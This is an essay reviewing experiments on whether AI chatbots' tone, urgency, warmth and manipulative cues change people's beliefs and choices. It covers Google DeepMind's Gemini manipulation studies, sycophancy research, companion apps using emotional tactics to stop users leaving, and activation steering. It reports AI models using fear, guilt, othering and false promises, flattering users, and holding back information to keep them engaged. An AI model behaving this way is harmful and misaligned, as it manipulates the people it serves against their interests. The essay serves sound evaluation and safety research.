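In a chat, the two groups' conversations can come to differ in content, because tone affects what customers write and therefore what the assistant tells them. In *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a field experiment with a travel-planning chatbot, people who got an enthusiastic chatbot wrote longer prompts, while the neutral group's wording contained more questions and more positive emotion. The number of prompts did not differ, so counting messages would not have revealed these differences.

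Four designs limit the drift in different ways.

| Design | What it holds constant | Where content can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Swap one scripted turn | the assistant's rules and tone before the swap, and the facts in the swapped turn | every turn after the swap |
| Restrict the model to a fact sheet | the recommendation, the available facts and, if scripted, the order of the argument | which facts come up, and how much time each gets |
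| Pass a neutral model's answers through a style rewriter | the model that decides what to say, and its instructions | errors in rewriting, and the customer's own replies |
| Adjust the model's internal activations | the model's written instructions | anything the model says, because nothing ties it to particular facts |

**Swapping one turn** gives the tightest control. The assistant talks to everyone the same way until a set point, such as the recommendation, when a computer randomly inserts the plain or urgent version of a message from the frozen set. If the customer decides immediately afterwards, the conversation has no time to drift. Experiments on how companion apps answer a user's goodbye work this way. But one urgent message in a calm chat gives the customer little exposure to urgency, the change of tone may seem odd, and a message written in advance can't respond to what the customer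 has just said.

Yazan and colleagues fixed the opening turn instead. For each question, they took a correct and an incorrect answer from the neutral chatbot and had the warm chatbot rewrite both. They added the opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore the topic further to every warm answer. Participants could then chat freely with their chatbot, so only the opening answers matched. The additions may have introduced more than warmth, since the opening is flattery and the closing offer might encourage people to keep asking the chatbot when they could look elsewhere. The neutral chatbot wasn't entirely neutral either, since participants rated its warmth at 4.78 on average, against 5.66 for the warm one. The researchers concluded that people find even a chatbot's neutral manner warm.

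**A fact sheet** gives the model fixed material from which to write its own replies. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the prompt had separate layers for the recommendation, the task, the style and the participant's personal details, so the researchers could change one without changing the others. The model had to cover one stage of the argument per reply and answer questions briefly before returning to the script. Participants sent at least five messages, and the chat ended after ten minutes.

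Another model rated the transcripts, and an equivalence test on its ratings found that every condition used an equivalent amount of evidence. An ordinary test may find no difference only because it has too little data, whereas an equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin, here half a point on the rating scale. But two conversations can use equal amounts of evidence and still use different facts, with one customer hearing mostly about fees and another mostly about losses. A tester with a claim list can check for this by comparing which items each conversation covered.

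With a **style rewriter**, one model answers the customer in a neutral style and a second model rewrites each answer before she sees it. The control group's answers should also go through the rewriter, with instructions to keep them plain, for the same reason that Reber and colleagues compare rewrites with rewrites. The answering model's conversation history should contain its original neutral answers instead of the rewrites, so that the urgent wording can influence it only through what the customer says.

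Nobody can check the rewrites by hand while the customer waits. In *WRAVAL* (2026), a small model was asked to make "Could you please turn on the fan?" more casual. It replied with a promise to turn on the fan instead of rewriting the message, and the researchers needed an extra automated judge to detect such cases. In a live test, the system could send the neutral text whenever a rewrite failed the automated check. Customers would then see less of the assigned style, so the tester should report how often this happened and keep those customers in their randomly assigned groups.

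**Adjusting activations**, the numbers a model computes internally, changes its tone without any written instruction. Researchers can find a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a trait and add more or less of it while the model writes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. A multiplier, λ, ran from −1, the coldest and most formal version, to +1, the most eager for a relationship with the user. In a calibration study with 297 people, relationship-seeking increased steadily with λ and the text stayed about equally coherent. The method lets researchers vary a trait by degrees, and a participant can't easily override the tone by asking the model to drop it.

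Adjusting a model's activations gives a tester the least control over content. The trait that Kirk and colleagues adjusted included claims of lived experience and disclosures about the model's own life, which are content. People also rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalized on a 100-point scale, even when the model had no access to their earlier chats. The method can also damage the text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), it lowered the average score for staying on topic to 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two ways of prompting, and lowered coherence from about 88 to 49.3. A tester should therefore check coherence at every steering strength and give the model a fact sheet. Outsiders can use this method only on models with public weights, but developers can use it on their own models.

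### Why matching conversations afterwards fails

Letting the conversations drift and then comparing only the ones that turned out alike undoes the randomization. For example, if the tester keeps only the chats in which the customer asked about the rival fund, all those customers will have received an answer about it, but tone affects who asks.

Suppose each group has 1,000 customers, half cautious and half easy-going. Cautious customers buy the bank's fund 20% of the time and easy-going ones 50% of the time, whatever the tone and whether or not they ask anything. Urgency therefore has no effect on purchases, but it does change who asks about the rival fund. After plain messages, 80% of both types ask. After urgent ones, 80% of the cautious customers still ask, but only 20% of the easy-going ones do.

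| | Plain | Urgent | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 350 of 1,000 buy (35%) | 350 of 1,000 buy (35%) | 0 points |
| Asked about the rival fund | 280 of 800 (35%) | 130 of 500 (26%) | −9 points |
| Did not ask | 70 of 200 (35%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | +9 points |

Urgency falsely appears to put off customers who asked, because the urgent group's askers are mostly cautious people, and it falsely appears to raise sales among those who didn't ask. Adjusting statistically for the number of messages or chat length can produce the same kind of false effect. Matching on anything the tester recorded before the conversation, such as age or initial preference, is safe because the assistant's tone can't have changed it.

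Matching can also hide a real effect. If urgent messages increase sales of the expensive fund by discouraging customers from asking about the cheap one, comparing only customers who asked excludes those the messages discouraged.

Rahman and colleagues sensibly treated the shorter conversations as a side effect of the personalization and kept the unadjusted comparison as their main result. Adding conversation time and message count to the analysis hardly changed the estimated effect of personal framing. This is somewhat reassuring, but the adjusted figure could have the bias described above.

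The unadjusted comparison measures the total effect of giving the assistant an urgent style, including its effect on the questions customers ask. This is probably what a bank most needs to know before launch. To learn how much of the effect comes from tone alone, the tester can also run the frozen message pairs and report, for each group, which items on the claim list customers had received before deciding.

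### Ordinary style and elicited style

The assistant wrote the urgent messages so far because a tester asked for urgency. It may write that way for customers often, or never. A test of its *ordinary style* uses the replies it gives under its launch instructions, which are probably what customers will see. A test of its *elicited style* uses the most manipulative replies the tester can get from it, which show what could happen if a business told the assistant to sell harder.

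The two tests build their pairs in opposite directions. To test ordinary style, the tester collects replies in which the assistant was urgent without prompting and rewrites them to be plain. To test elicited style, the tester takes plain replies and asks the model to make them as urgent as the claim list allows. The results can differ even if the wording is similar, because removing a trait from texts that have it may have a larger or smaller effect than adding it to texts that lack it. Reber and colleagues found that these two effects on reward scores could differ substantially. In the savings case, the assistant might turn urgent mainly with hesitant customers, and urgency may affect those customers differently from others.

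*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used live chats, giving some participants a chatbot with a baseline prompt and others one with a prompt that made it more sycophantic. This comparison does not isolate style, because sycophancy can change what a chatbot endorses as well as how it sounds. Akbulut and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's studies, which had two levels of steering. In the explicit condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. In the non-explicit condition, they gave it the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. The non-explicit condition is closer to ordinary behaviour, but an ordinary assistant has no hidden goal, so a developer would need a third condition with the prompt it intends to release.

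A small effect from elicited style is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the tester may have written a poor prompt. Someone with more time or a commercial motive could write a better one.

No developer appears to have published a matched-content test of a model before releasing it, though the many long documents that accompany releases may contain one. Google DeepMind's studies come closest. Their first results appeared in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, and the 2026 paper by Akbulut and colleagues gives the methods. But the control group read static cards, while the others had a conversation of at least five exchanges in which the model chose its own arguments, so the one-sided case that participants saw was not the same for everyone. Comparing the two steered groups would be nearer to a matched test, since both talked to the same model. It still would not isolate style, because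 the researchers' list of manipulative cues includes false promises, which add content.

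## Measuring what people decide: Google DeepMind's studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people, one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Their paper is probably the fullest account any developer has given of a manipulation test on people. It includes the tasks, the texts that the control groups read and the raw counts, so readers can work out what each outcome means and recalculate the effects.

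### The design

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, the computer picked one of three proposals for their country, such as ending federal funding for American public broadcasters, and they gave their opinion of it. In the finance studies, they split an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose a concern, such as poor sleep, and rated their preference between two supplements, one of which worked better but had worse or less certain side effects.

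The computer then randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. Two groups chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side. One of these groups got the explicitly steered model, which was instructed to use manipulative cues, and the other got the non-explicitly steered model, which was instructed not to deceive. The third group turned over cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and received two offers, one of which involved money.

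| Subject | Opinion | Free offer | Offer involving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | support for the proposal | sign a petition | donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | split between two funds | discuss the chosen split with a financial adviser | stake up to $1 of extra bonus on that split |
| Health | preference between two supplements | ask a health adviser about the chosen one | give up part of a bonus for a trial of it |

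The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, and the researchers told participants so at the end. In the policy studies, they barred participants from leaving the browser window to prevent them from looking up the campaign groups. This also kept participants from checking the model's claims, which a suspicious user at home could do quickly.

### Beliefs, choices and money

Stated beliefs are easy to collect, and researchers can detect small changes in them. But moving a slider has no consequences for participants, and some may move it because they think the researchers want them to. A chatbot that argues hard for one side probably makes the study's purpose more obvious than a set of cards does.

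The researchers turned the 0–100 scale into two yes-or-no outcomes. *Flipped belief* applies to people who started on the opposite side from the one the model or cards favoured, and counts those who crossed the midpoint. *Strengthened belief* applies to people who started on the favoured side or at exactly 50, and counts those who moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 60 has to reach 80, and someone who starts at 90 has to reach 95. These rules discard a lot of information, since a person who moves from 49 to 51 counts as flipped but one who moves from 10 to 49 does not.

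Choosing a split forces a trade-off, because more money in one fund means less in the other. Economists call a task *incentive-compatible* if people do best by acting on what they really believe. The split did not quite meet this definition. The $1,000 was imaginary, and participants learned about the extra $1 only after locking their answer, so that incentive could affect only whether they backed the split.

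The free offers measure commitment. A signature is fairly easy to interpret, but a request to see an adviser is ambiguous because someone who wants a professional's opinion before acting may be protecting themselves from the chatbot.

Giving up money is the strongest evidence of the four, since a participant who only wants to please the researchers has to pay to do so. The amounts were small, though, and the tasks gave participants different financial incentives. A donation returns nothing to the donor, while the staked $1 could double, stay the same or halve, for an average return of about $1.17 if those results were equally likely. Staking the dollar is reasonable whatever the chatbot recommended, and 52% of the control group did so, compared with 12% who donated.

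The offers also matched the participant's own final choice. If the model argues for the risky fund, but a participant ignores it, keeps most of her money in the steady fund and stakes her $1 on that, she still counts as having acted. The finance and health offers therefore measure people's willingness to act on their final view, which a chat could increase just by making the subject more interesting. The paper is inconsistent about petitions, which take the model's side in its list of metrics but the participant's side in its description of the task. The two sides are the same only for people who ended up agreeing with the model.

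Testers cannot assume that beliefs and actions change together. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about eight real petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, instructing the model to provide information about the issue was one of the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

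Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was only 0.05. With so few conditions, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. Exploratory analysis suggested why the correlation was low, as opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A test that measures only belief would largely miss the second group. However, the two outcomes don't always diverge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's advantage over people in changing attitudes extended to real-money donations, for which AI was compared with professional canvassers.

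### What the studies found

The percentages below come from the raw counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The odds ratios compare each chat group with the card group. A dagger marks a difference that is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit | Explicit | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
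| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39† | 1.46† |
| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83† | 2.10† |
| Policy: petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25† | 1.34† |
| Policy: donation | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53† | 4.76† |
| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05† | 3.44† |
| Finance: adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 | 1.20 |
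| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38† | 1.52† |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73† | 1.04 |
| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42† |
| Health: adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Health: supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

The largest odds ratio is 4.76, for strengthened belief in finance under explicit steering. But the rate of strengthened belief under explicit steering was lower in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). The odds ratio is large because so few people in the finance control group strengthened their belief. For flipped beliefs, by contrast, the explicitly steered model had both its highest rate and its highest odds ratio in finance.

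The researchers acknowledge that the strength of the baseline varied between topics and may explain part of the ranking. The control cards on policy gave short arguments presented as summaries of search results, and those on finance gave the views of imaginary analysts. The health cards quoted invented reviews attributed to focus-group participants, one of them headed "Out cold in 15 minutes!" An enthusiastic review is already persuasive in style, so the health chatbot had a stronger baseline to beat.

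Akbulut and colleagues also raise a harmless explanation for part of the finance result. Talking to the model may have helped people engage with technical details better than cards could, in which case some of the belief change came from the model explaining those details.

In health, people who chatted with the non-explicitly steered model were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. The adjusted p-value was 0.041, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, so this reversal should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Participants in that group rated the model's knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 in the policy studies, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made the model stick closely to the supplied information.

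Explicit steering in health flipped 55% of eligible participants, 14 percentage points more than non-explicit steering. This difference does not show that manipulative cues work, because nobody counted them in the health conversations. Participants also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable and more helpful, so the prompt may have just produced a better conversation.

### Why more manipulation did not clearly mean more influence

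A second language model checked every reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning" (setting up an out-group and blaming it). The model sometimes used manipulative cues without being told to, although it did have a hidden goal. In simulated conversations where its only task was to help the user decide, the rate was 1.9%.

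The four policy outcomes barely differed between the two chat groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Across policy, finance and health, three of the twelve differences were significant: strengthened belief in finance and both belief outcomes in health. No behavioural outcome differed significantly. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy, so a developer has to measure both.

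The conclusion is sound advice for testers, but manipulative cues may still have an effect. The explicitly steered group was ahead in all twelve comparisons, sometimes by a fraction of a point. These comparisons are not independent, because the same people contribute to several of them, but the pattern fits a small effect better than no effect. For flipped beliefs on policy, the difference was about 3.4 points. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −2.7 to 9.5 points. The data therefore cannot rule out an effect of 8 points, which could matter a great deal.

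The groups' experiences may also have differed less than the rates of 30.3% and 8.8% suggest. If cues occurred independently across replies, about 84% of five-reply chats in the explicitly steered group would contain at least one, compared with 37% in the non-explicit group. Cues probably cluster, but many people in the non-explicit group must still have seen one. A model told not to deceive may also rely more on good arguments. Cues could then have a real effect that is hidden because the non-explicit group's better arguments had an equal effect.

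Participants changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those with othering or attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. No single cue correlated significantly with behaviour. But the researchers randomized the model's instructions, not the individual cues, so these correlations cannot show which cues work. For example, the model might appeal to guilt mainly when people are already resisting, which would make guilt appear to backfire even if it had no effect.

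Errors by the automated judge make these correlations even harder to interpret. The judge matched expert labels on about 95% of clear examples. On a harder set, which the researchers built from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57% of the time. In a small sample of the hard cases, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between experts and laypeople was slightly below 0. Some of this disagreement reflects real uncertainty about what counts as an exaggerated risk or an unfair accusation, which a better judge would not remove.

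### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to accept both the free offer and the one involving money, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. British and American participants differed in 5 of the 12 comparisons listed in the appendix. American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen their beliefs and to donate in the policy studies.

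However, these tests pooled the card and chat groups within each country, so they compare how often people signed, donated or changed their minds overall, not how much the model influenced them. If Indian participants sign more petitions after reading cards as well as after chatting, their higher rate is not evidence that the model manipulates them more easily. To compare the model's influence, the tester would have to subtract the card group's rate from the chat groups' rate in each country and compare the differences.

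The topics also differed. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while the three British topics included private-school tax and high-speed rail. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in the countries where people will use it. This is sensible even if the topics explain the differences in results, because a developer still could not assume that a British result holds in India.

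### Adding a group that isolates style

No comparison in these studies isolates style. The card group could not ask questions, and content varied between all three groups. One extra group would help. Its participants would talk to the explicitly steered model, but a second model would rewrite each reply before they saw it, keeping every claim and removing pressure, guilt and alarm from the wording. Replies to the original explicit group should also go through the rewriter, with instructions to preserve the manipulative wording. If p is the share of participants who strengthen their belief, then:

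p(explicit) − p(cards) = [ p(explicit) − p(rewritten) ] + [ p(rewritten) − p(cards) ]

The first bracket is the effect of style, including how style changes the questions people ask. The second is the effect of all other differences between a one-sided chat and one-sided cards. In the finance studies, the left-hand side was 49 − 17 = 32 points. If 45% of the new group strengthened their belief (an invented figure), style would account for 4 of those points and the other differences for 28.

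A rewriter that keeps every claim could not fully remove several of the eight cues, because they are partly content. The researchers' definition of an appeal to fear includes inventing dangers, and a false promise is a claim about the future. The invented dangers and false promises would remain in flatter language, so the tester would attribute their effects to content. To measure those effects, the tester would need another group in which the rewriter also corrects false or exaggerated claims. According to King, Google DeepMind has released everything needed to run the human studies, so other researchers could build on those materials.

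### The trials before Gemini releases

The nine studies expanded on a smaller trial described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The trial recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 were in the adversarial condition, in which a model had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 saw flashcards. The trial measured belief change, petition signing and willingness to donate.

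The chatbots had a larger effect than the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the trial found no significant difference between the two models' effects on people. This fits the later finding about propensity, but the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. It is unclear from the report whether 421 people talked to each model or 421 were split between the two. Even with 421 people per model, a yes-or-no outcome near 50% would have to differ by about 10 percentage points between the models for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

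Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives one figure for the next model, a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change compared with a non-AI baseline. This matched the figure for Gemini 3 Pro and was below the company's alert threshold. The test used Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer.

The card does not include the baseline rate, so an odds ratio of 3.6 could mean a rise from 5% to 16% or from 40% to 71%. It also omits the number of participants and the subject they discussed, so readers cannot compare the 3.6 with the 4.76 from the finance studies. The reported figure is also a maximum, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

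### Bad choices, regret and lasting effects

Akbulut and colleagues treat a changed belief or action as outcome harm only if it goes against the person's interests, but their outcome measures do not record whether it did. Either fund could suit an investor, depending on how much she can afford to lose. Both supplements have drawbacks, and people can reasonably take either side on the policies. A participant who moves most of her money from the risky fund to the steady one counts as flipped even if the steady fund suits her better.

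In finance, a tester could solve this by offering two funds with identical holdings and different fees, as in the savings test. That would be less realistic, since people rarely face a choice with such a clear wrong answer, and some participants would spot it at once. For other decisions, the tester could ask people in advance what matters to them and check whether their final choice fits. The finance studies asked participants about their willingness to take risks, but only after the conversation, when the model could already have influenced their answers.

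The debriefing would have been a good time to measure regret. Participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check that they understood it. The researchers could then have shown them their earlier choices and asked whether they wanted to change any. If more people withdrew their choices after explicit steering than after non-explicit steering, that would suggest the cues had led them to decisions they did not endorse. Without this comparison, the withdrawal rate would be hard to interpret, because some people will back away from any choice once they learn that the chatbot had a hidden goal, and others will defend a bad decision to avoid looking foolish.

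The paper reports no follow-up with participants days or weeks later. If the effect of false urgency wears off overnight, it could still lead a customer to buy a fund on the spot, but it would matter less for a pension that takes three meetings to arrange. According to *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay on how developers present their tests, OpenAI's persuasion results for GPT-4o included effects measured both immediately and a week later.

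If researchers explain the deception straight away, they may undo the effect they want to measure later, but waiting a week leaves participants misled about sleeping tablets or their savings in the meantime. Using invented products reduces the danger because nobody can buy them, and a tester studying real policies could restrict the model to true statements. The problem will be harder to solve in the higher-stakes tests that King says Google DeepMind is exploring, on subjects such as deeply held personal beliefs.

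## How large the effects of tone and framing have been

Other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of style than Google DeepMind's did. Their estimates range from almost zero to more than one standard deviation, depending on how well the researchers held content constant and what they asked people to decide.

The studies use different scales, so a common unit, *Cohen's d*, helps in comparing their results. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ from one another. By convention, psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

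### Fixed words and fixed screens

The best-known framing experiment is also one of the best matched. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. In the gain version, the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The loss version described the same outcomes as deaths, so under the first programme 400 people would die. Of the 152 people who read the gain version, 72% chose the first programme, compared with 22% of the 155 who read the loss version.

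A 50-point gap is very large for a change in wording, and a later replication found a smaller one. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They estimated *d* at 0.60, compared with 1.13 for the original. A *d* of 0.60 means that roughly 64% of people choose the sure programme under one wording and 36% under the other.

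Even in this example, the two wordings may not have quite the same content. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean at least 200. David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people read it that way, and that the framing effect vanished when he made clear that the numbers were exact. Other researchers have still found an effect after clarifying the numbers, so the dispute remains open.

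The disease problem is also unusually sensitive to wording, because the two programmes save the same number of lives on average and participants know nothing else about them. Health messages are a more typical case, since people usually already have some view about flossing or sunscreen. In *The Relative Persuasiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behaviors*, Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen (2007) pooled 93 studies with 21,656 participants. Gain-framed messages, which describe the benefits of acting, were more persuasive than loss-framed messages, which describe the disadvantages of not acting, by a correlation of 0.03, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Their 2009 review found that loss-framed messages were more persuasive for screening and other ways of detecting disease, by a similarly tiny margin.

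In *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (2012), Kristel Gallagher and John Updegraff found a somewhat larger advantage for gain framing, a correlation of about 0.08, in studies that measured what people did to prevent illness. They found no reliable effect on attitudes or intentions. The messages in this literature are less closely matched than those in the disease problem, because a leaflet about healthy gums and one about lost teeth do not state the same facts.

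Websites can pressure people through layout as well as words. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) offered nearly 2,000 Americans a data-protection plan of doubtful value. When the screen gave a plain choice, 11% accepted. The share rose to 26% when the screens recommended acceptance and made refusal slightly awkward, and to 42% when people also had to get through further screens to refuse. Everyone was offered the same plan, but refusing it took more effort in the second and third groups, so these figures mix the effects of wording and obstruction.

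Their second experiment tested tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well, and "must act now" messages did not increase purchases. The urgency result counts against concerns about a savings assistant that hurries its customers, but a single line on a survey screen is a weak test. A chatbot can repeat the pressure, answer objections and press harder when the customer hesitates.

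### The same verdict in a warmer voice

One of the closest things to a matched test of an AI's tone comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, took four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each time, the forum had judged the person in the wrong and OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the person's side. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage.

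The researchers had 804 people imagine being the person in one of these disputes and read an AI's reply. The reply said either that they were in the wrong or that they weren't, and each verdict came in two styles, one neutral and machine-like and the other informal and warm, like a close friend. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

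| Change in the reply | Sense of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable instead of critical verdict | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Warm instead of neutral style | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The style figures are averages of the estimates for the two verdicts in the study's 2025 preprint. Neither style effect differs reliably from zero. The verdict effects are about 1.3 and 0.9 standard deviations and the style effects about 0.07 and 0.01, based on standard deviations derived from the preprint's confidence intervals.

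Style could still have a modest effect. With the critical verdict, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of warmth on people's sense of being right ran from −0.16 to 0.47 points, and 0.47 is nearly a quarter of the verdict's effect. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a sycophantic model's style is unlikely to protect people from it, which seems right. But they tested friendliness, which is very different from making people feel guilty or rushed, so a tester can learn little from the result about a pushy assistant.

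The texts were not perfectly matched either. GPT-4o was told to keep the content the same when it wrote the warm versions, but for the pregnancy dispute it changed more than the tone. The neutral critical reply told the person that such insensitivity probably explained why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The warm reply dropped that accusation and added that he probably hadn't meant to upset anyone. A rater checking both replies against a list of claims would have rejected the pair. The softer content could have cancelled out some of the warmer tone's effect or produced an effect of its own, and the averages don't show which.

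Style had some effect on how people saw the adviser. When the verdict was critical, warmth raised ratings of the model's morality and integrity by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 7. When the verdict was favourable, warmth lowered them by about 0.22, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant. People's stated likelihood of using the model again followed the same pattern. Warmth may make people more willing to accept criticism and more likely to recognise flattery. Even if tone doesn't change someone's immediate decision, it could still affect how often they come back for advice.

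The same team also ran a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. The content was meant to vary while the tone stayed fixed, so both versions of the model were instructed to be polite, respectful and empathic, but one treated the user's actions as justified and the other did not. People who talked to the approving version felt 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends than those who talked to the critical one, or about 0.6 and 0.3 standard deviations. The approving version suggested considering the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical one. Some of its influence may therefore have come from omitting that perspective, which is a difference in content even though it involves no false statement.

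### One line at the goodbye

The companion-app experiments change only one scripted turn, which makes them the most tightly controlled of the designs for live chat. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first tested six apps that offer an AI friend, partner or wellness coach. They sent each app 200 goodbyes after short conversations. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

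The researchers then built their own companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant picked one of three goodbye messages and received one of six fixed replies. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | *d* for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral good wishes | 16 seconds | 0.23 | (baseline) |
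| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 0.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 0.52 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 1.02 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did, and the last one, which the researchers classify as playing on a fear of missing out, had by far the largest effect. It is also the worst match for the neutral reply in content, because "one more thing" promises new information and holds it back, while the neutral reply offers nothing further to learn. In a sample of the conversations that continued, the researchers found curiosity in every one that followed this reply. The effect is real and companies can exploit it, but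 it reflects the withheld information more than the tone.

The other four replies have a subtler problem because their pleas and questions call for an answer, while the neutral reply's good wishes end the exchange. In the sampled conversations, 75.4% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% answered politely. The plea to stay added only about 0.7 messages per person, and much of that could be people saying goodbye again. A neutral reply that also asked something, such as whether the user would be back tomorrow, would have been a fairer baseline. The experiment also used only one wording for each tactic.

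A second experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" reply with the neutral one after chats of either 5 or 15 minutes. The effect was about the same at both lengths, so it did not require the longer chat. Enjoyment was no higher among people who got the "one more thing" reply, so the effect did not depend on that either.

De Freitas and colleagues then showed 1,137 other people the exchange and asked how they would respond to an app that behaved this way. People rated their intention to quit at 74 out of 100 after the arm-grabbing reply, compared with 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the "one more thing" reply. The "one more thing" reply had held people longest, and people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it did not make them more inclined to quit. Luguri and Strahilevitz similarly found that aggressive screens caused a backlash and mild ones did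 not. A developer that relies on complaints would therefore learn mainly about the clumsier tactics.

The stakes were low, of course. An extra minute and a half is a small price, and participants were being paid to chat.

### A month with a warmer model

Kirk and colleagues exposed people to the model for much longer but had less control over content. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of relationship-seeking, set by adjusting the model's activations, and had them talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The main comparison is between versions that sought a relationship and versions that avoided one, a larger difference than that between an ordinary chatbot and a warm one. In the researchers' own ratings of 100 models, the typical 2025 model was already slightly warm, at a multiplier of 0.28.

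Participants rated the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but not detectably more helpful (0.2 points). They were also sadder when conversations ended (by 6.0 points) and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8). The researchers found no effect on emotional or social health.

A warmer model's advantage in engagement fell from 11 points on the first day to 4 by the twentieth session. A month of talking to it raised belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points, but a separate study of people who had talked to the model only once did not find this effect. Most pre-release tests last one session, so they would overestimate how appealing a warm style is and miss slow changes in belief.

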